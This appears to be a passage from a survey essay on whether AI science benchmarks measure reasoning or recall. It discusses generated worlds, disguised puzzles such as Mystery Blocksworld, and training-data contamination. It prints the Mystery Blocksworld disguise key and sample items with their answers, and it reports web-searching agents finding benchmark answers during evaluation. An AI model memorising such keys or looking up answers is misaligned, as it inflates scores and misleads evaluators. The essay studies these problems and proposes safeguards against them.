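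Every model was better at repair than at diagnosis. In one session, Opus 4.6 wrongly concluded that gene G012 was stuck on, when the real fault was that G018 was stuck off. It blocked G012, and every trait still returned to normal because the block compensated for the fault in G018.

The companion study, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, looked for the reason in 420 sessions on 60 faulty organisms. The permitted experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of the organisms. Agents did no better when they ran more experiments than usual. For 43 organisms, at least one rival explanation fitted the initial symptoms, but an experiment could rule it out. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions.

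The models then received written records of past experiments and had to choose between two possible faults. When the record also included the results to expect from each fault, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predictions, they were right 51% to 74% of the time. They could also answer that the record didn't settle the matter but almost never did, so guessing would have given about 50%. The models seem to have had trouble working out what each fault implied. The test itself may have caused some of this difficulty, because the models never saw the formula that governs the organisms.

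In a test based on real biology, a model might skip this step by recalling the effect of switching off a particular gene. It can't do that with G012, so a generated world can expose a weakness that recall would otherwise hide.

The researchers also tested whether the models' predictions relied on expectations about real gene networks. They reversed every effect in 20 organisms, so that activators became inhibitors and vice versa. Six of the seven models predicted about equally well in both versions, and GPT-4o did better in the reversed one. With so few organisms, the test could have missed a difference of up to about 15 points. The reversal also left every link in place, so an expectation of feedback loops would have been correct in both versions.

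### When the generator learns from real biology

The links in LUCA are random and draw little on any real organism. A designer who wants more realistic worlds may instead have a program learn from real examples, but this can bring real science back into the generated worlds.

*Alien Biology* (Oblinger, 2025) proposes encoding thousands of real biological processes as formal structures and training a generator on them. The generator would produce new processes with similar patterns, and a separate step, called skinning, would add invented names and partial descriptions. An agent would then have to predict, control or cure the resulting organisms by experimenting on them. The proposal includes no results from models.

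Oblinger argues that success in such a world can't come from memorised answers, partly because the generator would be too small to store the details of Earth's biology and could keep only general patterns. For example, it might learn that metabolism often runs in cycles, but not which molecules take part in the Krebs cycle, a loop of reactions that cells use to extract energy from food.

A small generator can't store all of biology, but it could store a few famous parts of it. Picking eight molecules from a list of a thousand takes only about 80 bits. In the Krebs cycle, a two-carbon unit joins a four-carbon molecule to make a six-carbon one, which loses two carbons one at a time and then turns back into the original four-carbon molecule. If a generated cycle kept those carbon counts, a model could recognise it whatever the molecules were called, and the generated cycle would just be the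 Krebs cycle renamed.

Invented names can leak information too. Oblinger would train the name generator on biologists' practice of naming things by function. If the generator learned that names ending in "-ase" usually belong to enzymes, the agent could guess a molecule's function from its name. Oblinger treats this as a setting the test writer can adjust, since some tests may be meant to include clues.

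The other reason Oblinger gives is that the test measures how well an agent can apply general strategies, such as changing one variable at a time, and assumes that the agent already knows them. This is a sensible way to treat strategies, but it doesn't deal with a model that recognises a particular cycle and recalls how it behaves. To check for this, a designer could discard any generated system that closely matches one of the training examples, then run an identification probe on the rest.

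### Imagined creatures look like Earth's animals

Many invented worlds come from a writer instead of a generator. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published experiments in which people imagined animals from another planet. As *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work* recounts, most of the creatures had sense organs, limbs and two matching sides, like animals on Earth. Ward called this tendency structured imagination and found it in professional science-fiction writers as well as students.

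Recent examples have a similar effect. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (1993), Smith, Ward and Schumacher showed some people three sample designs before asking them to invent their own. In all three experiments, these people were more likely to include features of the samples than those who saw no samples. A test writer who has just read a textbook chapter may likewise include features of the chapter in an invented world.

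*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that such tasks prompt people to think of familiar things. Someone asked to draw an "animal", for example, naturally thinks of a dog. People may therefore be more inventive than the experiments suggest, but this doesn't help test writers, who are prompted in the same way when they set out to invent an "organism" or an "ecosystem".

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) gave Ward's task to ten language models. Three other models judged each description on ten features, such as symmetry, movement and reproduction, and gave a point for each feature that differed in kind from those of Earth's animals. A creature that rolls gets a point for movement, but one with six legs doesn't, because it still walks. One hundred people also did the plain version of the task.

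| Who described the creature | Instruction | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Imagine a creature on an alien planet | 1.93 |
| Models | Imagine a creature on an alien planet | 2.16 to 6.88 |
| Models | The planet has ten times Earth's gravity | 0.34 to 4.18 |
| Models | The planet has oceans of ammonia | 3.67 to 5.94 |
| Models | Make it as different from Earth's creatures as possible | 8.68 to 9.87 |

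The ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. With the plain instruction, GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07. One of its creatures, the "lanternback", has glass plates along its spine, but it also has six legs and a head, grazes in herds and hides its young from predators.

The gap between people and models doesn't show that models are more inventive. Any feature a description omits counts as Earth-like, so longer descriptions tend to score higher, and paid volunteers have little reason to write at length. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen add that the models were probably trained on a lot of science fiction, and perhaps on Ward's own task, so an unearthly creature may come from the training data.

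The high scores in the last row measure how a creature is built and lives, not the rules that govern its world, so they are less reassuring to a test writer than they seem. A cloud of crystals that feeds on radiation would score well, but if a second kind of cloud feeds on the first, the two populations may still follow the textbook predator-prey equations. Asking a writer to be more imaginative mostly changes surface details, which renaming can already disguise. It is safer to have a program draw the relations at random and let the writer describe the result.

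When one model writes a world and a similar model takes the test, the two may also tend to invent similar things. The second model could then guess the first model's choices without recognising any real science behind them. A high baseline score without the data would reveal this.

### Where recall ends and skill begins

Some of what a model has learned remains useful even in a completely random world, such as that gene networks often contain feedback loops, that blocking a gene and boosting it usually have opposite effects, and that a surprising experiment should be repeated. Few people would call using this knowledge cheating. But a model that has learned that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells can answer a question about which gene marks them without using the data.

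Generated worlds suggest a way to tell these two kinds of knowledge apart. Suppose a program generates a thousand organisms. Whatever is true of nearly all of them, such as the presence of feedback loops, is general knowledge. Whether gene G004 inhibits gene G011 varies from one organism to the next, so an agent can learn it only by experiment. In real biology, a model may already have stored the corresponding fact about two named genes.

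Some general knowledge is enough to answer the question. A model that recognises the predator-prey equations can predict which population peaks first without using the data, but not how many prey there were in the tenth year. So whether a piece of knowledge counts as recall depends on both the question and how general the knowledge is.

Tests should arguably give credit for recognising a familiar structure in an unfamiliar place, because much of scientific skill consists of doing this. A physicist who sees that a new equation describes a weight on a spring can use everything known about springs, and seeing this takes insight, particularly if the equation is in an unusual form. A test that penalised such recognition would favour solvers who work everything out from scratch, which is not how scientists do new research. It could also understate what a model could contribute to research, since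 most new problems contain some old structure.

Evaluators have a reason to leave known structures out of generated worlds. If a structure comes with a ready-made solution, the model may do no reasoning after it recognises the system. Its score then depends on how well known the structure is, so an evaluator learns little about how the model would handle a problem with no known counterpart.

The first argument is stronger if the evaluator wants to predict how useful a model will be in practice, and the second if the evaluator wants to measure reasoning by itself. A generator can serve both purposes if the evaluator draws one set of worlds with well-known structures and another without them. The evaluator could match the sets for size, noise and difficulty and report the two scores separately. The difference between the scores would estimate how much recognizing the structures helps the model.

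### The same steps in two sciences

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning without inventing a world. Their benchmark has 144 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair come from different sciences and are meant to need the same steps but different facts. If a model solves one and fails the other, the researchers attribute the difference to missing knowledge.

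In one pair of problems, a liquid flows at 18 metres per second through a pipe 2 cm wide, and the solver has to find its speed where the pipe widens to 3 cm. The answer is 8 metres per second. In the chemistry version, gas passes through a membrane, and the solver has to find the flow per square centimetre where the area grows from 4 to 6 square centimetres.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems. Three models, including Sonnet, then rated each pair on whether the logic matched, the knowledge differed, the difficulty was similar, and each problem was complete.

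Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to test what a model gains from extended reasoning. They made five comparisons between a model that reasons at length and one that doesn't, two of which used the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning version solved a problem that the other version got wrong. If reasoning improves the procedure, they argued, gains should appear on both problems in a pair. Of the 69 pairs with any gain, 63 had it on only one problem. They concluded that, on short problems like these, extended reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts.

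The numbers don't support that conclusion very well. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems that it had missed without it, and missed 20 that it had solved. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 8 and 9. We would expect this if switching modes changed some answers at random. If 21 gains fell at random among 288 problems, fewer than one pair on average would have a gain on both sides. Qwen had two such pairs and Gemini had none, so chance alone would produce a similarly high share of one-sided gains.

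One-sided gains can also arise when reasoning does help, because if the model already solves the easier problem in a pair without extended reasoning, only the harder one can improve. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figure as an upper bound.

Some of the pairs are also less alike than the design requires. In the pipe problem, the solver must square the ratio of the widths, while the membrane problem gives the areas directly. Another pair matches the gas law, which needs a multiplication and a division, with a formula for acidity that needs a square root and a logarithm. Both problems fit the pattern "recall a formula, substitute and compute", but sharing that pattern is a much looser match than an isomorphism.

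The third pair of problems involves finding the probability that an average falls within a certain range, once for people's oxygen intake and once for the strength of salt solutions. Both need the same theorem from statistics, so this pair doesn't test different knowledge either. The printed answer to both is 0.6247, which is right for oxygen, but the salt answer should be about 0.878. A model that solved both correctly would get credit for only one, and the benchmark could count the other as a gap in the model's knowledge of chemistry.

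Giving a model each problem with and without the formula it needs would separate the two abilities more directly. If the model fails without the formula and succeeds with it, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it fails both times, the difficulty lies in the procedure or the arithmetic. Running each problem several times would show how often answers change by chance.

A generator could also describe the same random network in two ways, once as genes that switch each other on and off and once as valves that open and close each other, with the same numbers and the same permitted experiments. A model would have no stored facts about either version. If it did better with the genes across many such pairs, the advantage would have to come from the general ideas or habits that a biological description evokes.

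## When published disguises enter training data

An organism newly generated at random by a program appears in no textbook, but if researchers publish it in a test, along with its wiring and the right answers, later models may train on it. Renamed genes and changed laws can enter training data the same way. **Exposure** is the presence of a test item, or of the key to its disguise, in a model's training data. It can make a disguise ineffective even if the disguise worked perfectly when the test was published.

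### What a model can learn from a published test

| What the model learns | Example | What removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The solution to puzzle 217 | New puzzles |
| The key from invented names to real ones | Velds are rabbits | New names |
| The rules of the invented world | Gravity weakens as r<sup>1.5</sup> | Newly drawn rules |
| The style of disguise | Puzzles with odd verbs are usually about stacking blocks | A different kind of disguise |

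None of these remedies can replace the others. New questions about velds don't help if the model has already learned that velds are rabbits. New names make that association useless, but a model that has memorized a benchmark's altered law of gravity can apply it to planets with any names.

The style of disguise is the hardest to deal with, because a model that has practised on thousands of disguised puzzles may have become better at handling unfamiliar terms, or may have learned only what such puzzles usually turn out to be. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that training on similarly structured material can raise a score without showing any general ability. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), changing the amount of text from one set of science questions in the training data also changed scores on several other benchmarks.

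### Mystery Blocksworld

Mystery Blocksworld is a well-documented example of a published disguise. In the original puzzle, a solver with one hand rearranges stacks of blocks. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, kept the rules but replaced the words with misleading ones.

| Original meaning | Disguised word |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
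| Put a block on the table | Succumb |
| Put a block on another block | Overcome |
| Take a block off another block | Feast |
| Nothing is on top of the block | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| One block is on top of another | Craves |

Suppose block B is on block C and the goal is to put C on B instead. The solver takes B off C, puts B on the table, picks up C and puts it on B. In the disguised version, the solver feasts B from C, succumbs B, attacks C and overcomes C from B. The prompt states every rule, so a solver can find the plan without knowing what the words stand for. For example, one rule states that attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony and results in pain.

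The practice of disguising test problems is older than language models. Drew McDermott brought disguised puzzles into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked on any problem, not just familiar ones.

With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 puzzles in the ordinary wording, 26 with the misleading words and 12 with random strings. Without the example, it solved 210, 1 and 0. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from matching patterns in the names. They also gave 50 people a puzzle in the ordinary wording, and 39 solved it, but this doesn't show how much the misleading words would slow a person down.

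These scores are now out of date, partly because the test is public. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) released about 26,250 prompts, including both kinds of disguise, along with the scripts that produce them. Any later model could have trained on the exact puzzles and verbs.

### Exposure or harder names

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Within a week, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on the published puzzles. The paper also tested versions that replaced the misleading words with new random strings, to check whether the model had seen the published puzzles in training.

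| Names | Solved, out of 600 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 587 | 97.8 |
| Published misleading words | 317 | 52.8 |
| Fresh random strings | 224 | 37.3 |

The best earlier model in their comparison had solved less than 5% of the puzzles with the published words. Exposure to those words can't explain o1-preview's 37.3% on the fresh strings, so much of the improvement must have come from something else. The follow-up *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found the same pattern in a second puzzle, about delivering packages, with a new disguise. Newer models do even better, and the strongest one that Corrêa and colleagues tested kept 94% of its score under random names.

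That leaves the drop of 15.5 points between the published words and the fresh strings, which is larger than the sampling error of about 5.6 points either way with 600 puzzles in each condition. The drop could mean that o1-preview had learned the published vocabulary, but random strings may also be harder to keep track of. The researchers had also changed the prompt format, which could have moved the score in either direction.

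Even when the puzzle was new, models solved more puzzles disguised with the misleading words than with random strings. GPT-4 solved 26 with the misleading words and 12 with random strings, and an older model, Instruct-GPT3, solved 14 and 5. Those numbers are small, but a later experiment found a similar pattern. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, generated new vocabularies for Blocksworld and other puzzles and tested each one on five puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 72% of the Blocksworld puzzles when a small language model had invented deceptive names, and 44% when the names were random English words. Both sets of names were new, so prior exposure to the vocabulary cannot explain the 28-point gap.

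DeepSeek-R1 solved 55% and 56% under the same two conditions, so the effect of the names depends on the model. Because the experiment used random words instead of random strings, it doesn't measure how much harder the strings were for o1-preview. It does show that a gap as large as o1-preview's can arise without exposure.

A better control would use new misleading words. An evaluator could ask people to write 19 more sets under the same instructions, then run the same puzzles in the same format with all 20 sets. If exposure made no difference, the published set would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. The evaluator could also keep the published words but swap their meanings, so that "attack" means putting a block down and "succumb" means picking one up. A model that relied on the published key would try to "attack" a block with an empty hand, which the new rules forbid.

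Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote a prompt that explained what each disguised term meant, suggested that the model think in terms of blocks, and asked it to translate its plan back into the disguised terms. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the puzzles, so learning those meanings in training would probably not have helped it much.

Stronger models may get more from a key that translates the new names, but they also need one less. Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of each new name from the rules. It recovered most of them, even for vocabularies with which it had failed to plan, and it planned well once the researchers had rewritten the task in the recovered words. A published key lets a model skip this step. Valmeekam and colleagues gave part of the key to Mystery Blocksworld in their 2023 paper, including that "attack" stands for picking up a block, and printed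 all of it in 2024 with the translation prompt. They also printed an example with the random strings, so models trained since then may have seen those too.

### Learning a key that nobody published

Keeping the key secret may not be enough if the evaluator publishes a lot of information under fixed invented names. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney.

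Identifying the place requires combining several statements. A distance from Sydney puts it on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city generally leaves the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance determines which one is correct. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city wouldn't reveal the answer, and added noise so that the distances wouldn't match figures the model had memorised.

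They trained ten copies of the model on about 5,000 statements for each of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with a number standing in for each city's name. They then asked which city each number stood for, with none of the statements in the prompt and no written reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a food eaten in the numbered city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

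An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 statements in its prompt and again allowed no written reasoning. The models had therefore probably worked out the cities during training. An evaluator reading such a model's answers would find no step where it decoded the name.

Suppose a benchmark always calls the gene PECAM1 "G21386" and its makers publish many results about where G21386 is active. A later model might learn which gene it is, even though the makers kept the key private. Using new names in each release would break the link, because facts about the gene would no longer accumulate under one name.

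The experiment was an easy case, with five world-famous cities and thousands of statements on one narrow task. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to do the same with more complex information. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so newer models may be better at it. The team also got similar results from Llama 3 on a task about logical variables. Two later papers, both from 2025, support the general finding in other settings but do not repeat the test with cities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes models that trained on consistently risky choices and then called themselves risky, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* studies how models use facts from earlier training to interpret new examples.

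### Keeping a test out of training data

Some test writers put a **marker string**, a long random code, in every file of a test and ask developers not to train on any document that contains it. This takes almost no effort, and it would protect the answers, the key and the rules together if every developer cooperated. But people can copy a question without the code. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that questions from medical exams had spread to forums, question banks and exam-preparation sites, where a filter that looks for the code would miss them.

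Evaluators can also use a marker to check for exposure. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has trained on some document that contained the code, though perhaps only a discussion of the test. Evaluators learn little from a model's failure to complete the code.

A private test set gives stronger protection, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes like the unsupported answers that Zhang and Li found in BAISBench. If the evaluator runs the test on a company's own servers, the company still receives every question, though not the answers.

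Releasing a generator instead of a fixed set of items lets outsiders inspect the method while the evaluator generates new items for each test. PlanBench already contains a program that generates new block puzzles, but that alone would not be enough for Mystery Blocksworld, because the published key still works on new puzzles that use the same verbs. The generator also has to choose new names and, for an invented world, new rules. Even then, a developer could train a model on as many samples from it as they liked.

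Drawing new names for every run takes little effort and makes any memorised key useless. The trading benchmark in an earlier section does this. The evaluator should still use several sets of names, since a change in score from one year to the next might otherwise reflect only the choice of names.

### Laws newer than the model

SciGame, the benchmark of original and altered laws, also avoids exposure by using discoveries too recent to be in the models' training data. For this collection, Zhao and colleagues took 24 sets of relations from 23 papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. They accepted a paper only if both its first preprint and its journal publication came after the tested model's reported training cutoff. These laws need no disguise because the model should not have memorized them.

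The table shows how well this worked by giving the range of no-data baseline results across nine models that saw a description of the task but no measurements or candidate formulas.

| Result without data | Classic laws (%) | Newly published laws (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 13 to 37 | 0 |
| All predictions within tolerance | 20 to 60 | 0 to 24 |

No model wrote down a new law exactly. We would expect this if the models had recalled the exact formulas for the classic laws, though the new laws may also be more complicated. GPT-6 Astra still made accurate predictions in 24% of its runs on the new laws, presumably by working from the description and established physics. A date filter removes the stored answer, but a model may still be able to derive it from background science.

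The filter also depends on the cutoff dates that developers report, and GPT-6 Astra's was 30 April 2026, the day the collection's window opened. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter cannot rule out exposure. A result may also have circulated in a talk or thesis before its first preprint. The protection is temporary because the next generation of models can train on these papers, so Zhao and colleagues built their collection process so that others can rerun it with later dates.

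### Tests that agents can look up

An agent with internet access can find a published test during the evaluation, even if the test was never in its training data. Wang and colleagues distinguished between search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain the question with its answer. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, a web-searching agent, on six sets of medical questions.

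On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent opened a page with both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It was 97.5% accurate when it found the answer but no separate page with only the question, and 84.4% accurate when it found only links to likely sources. The commercial agent Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set. Overall, such leaks raised scores by up to an estimated 4%.

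That estimate assumes the questions in each group were equally hard, which seems doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent scored only 62% when it found the question without the answer. Finding a question should not make it harder to answer, so these questions were probably harder than the others.

Disguised tests may be especially easy to look up. A search for the marker gene of endothelial cells returns many pages about biology, but a search for "province", "harmony" and "craves" together could lead to Mystery Blocksworld and its key. A published random string is an even better search term because it appears nowhere else. Fresh names prevent such searches. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in a closed environment or keeping a full record of their searches so someone can check what they opened.

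### Estimating exposure

The most direct check is to search the training data, which is possible only when the developer has released it. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched the full training set of the open model OLMo-2 for every sentence of an unpublished collection. Its main experiments used only models with released training data because the researchers knew of no reliable way to detect exposure when the data are secret.

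A search of training data for a disguised test should cover the original as well as the disguised version. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a study of programs with scrambled names, compared the unscrambled source files with OLMo's disclosed training data. It also compared individual pieces of code after standardising their syntax, which can find some copies that exact file matching would miss.

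Without access to the training data, an evaluator can compare the model's score on published items with its score on fresh items:

estimated effect of exposure = score on published items − score on fresh items

The two sets must be equally hard. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 security puzzles that had official solutions online with 65 that did not, and found that models tended to do worse on the first group. That is some evidence against a large benefit from published solutions, but the puzzles did not come from one generator, and those with solutions online may have been harder.

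A generator solves this problem, since new items differ from the published ones only by chance. But if a model solves about half of 600 published items and half of 600 fresh ones, the difference between the two scores still has a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points. Unlimited fresh items would only reduce it to 4 points, because the number of published items is fixed.

To find out what the model has learned, the evaluator can vary the puzzles and the names separately. Suppose a model gets these scores:

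| | Published names (%) | Fresh names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published puzzles | 70 | 51 |
| Fresh puzzles | 62 | 50 |

Memorised answers add 8 points (70 − 62) with the published names but only 1 with fresh names, so the model can hardly use them once the names change. On fresh puzzles, the published names add 12 points (62 − 50). Because the published names may just be easier, the evaluator can attribute those 12 points to the key only after testing several sets of fresh names.

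Tests built on a fixed set of real data need a different kind of comparison. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* describes one that uses altered copies of a table. One copy replaces the column names and categories with codes. Another draws each column's values independently, which preserves how common each value is but not the real rows. A model that does as well on this copy as on the original probably knows the typical values rather than the table's contents. A third consistently swaps the values within each column, so a memorised entry is always wrong.

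For the cleanest comparison, the evaluator generates one large set, publishes a randomly chosen half and keeps the other half private. Any later difference between the halves, beyond chance, is due to exposure. Bisharat and colleagues used the same logic to compare seen and unseen specifications, but they did the training themselves.

Developers can go further. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that they deliberately insert a few randomly chosen test items into the training data. The developer then knows how the model behaves on items it has certainly seen, and can use this to calibrate an estimate of *p*, the probability that any other item was exposed. Another estimate, *q*, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the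 corrected score for an item is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)*y*

A correct answer with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.4 counts as 0.46 instead of 1. Dropping the suspicious items would be simpler, but if the exposed items were the hard ones, the score on the remaining items would be too high.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data contained the test items. About ten inserted items were enough to calibrate *p*, but estimating *q* took much more data. When simple detectors had to pick the exposed item from a pair, they were right 52% to 56% of the time if it had appeared once in training, and at least 98% of the time if it had appeared 64 times or more. A single appearance may also matter less, since *Train Once, Answer All* found that the effect of exposure on scores shrank as training went on.

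All these comparisons can miss the benefit of practice. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-3 extra training on 1,000 ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, none of which were in the test. It then solved 122 of the 600 test puzzles, whereas the original model had solved 6 with a worked example in the prompt. Comparing published and fresh puzzles would not have revealed this exposure, because the practice would have helped equally with both. To detect it, an evaluator would need to compare Blocksworld with a puzzle that has different rules but is about as hard for models that haven't practised on either.
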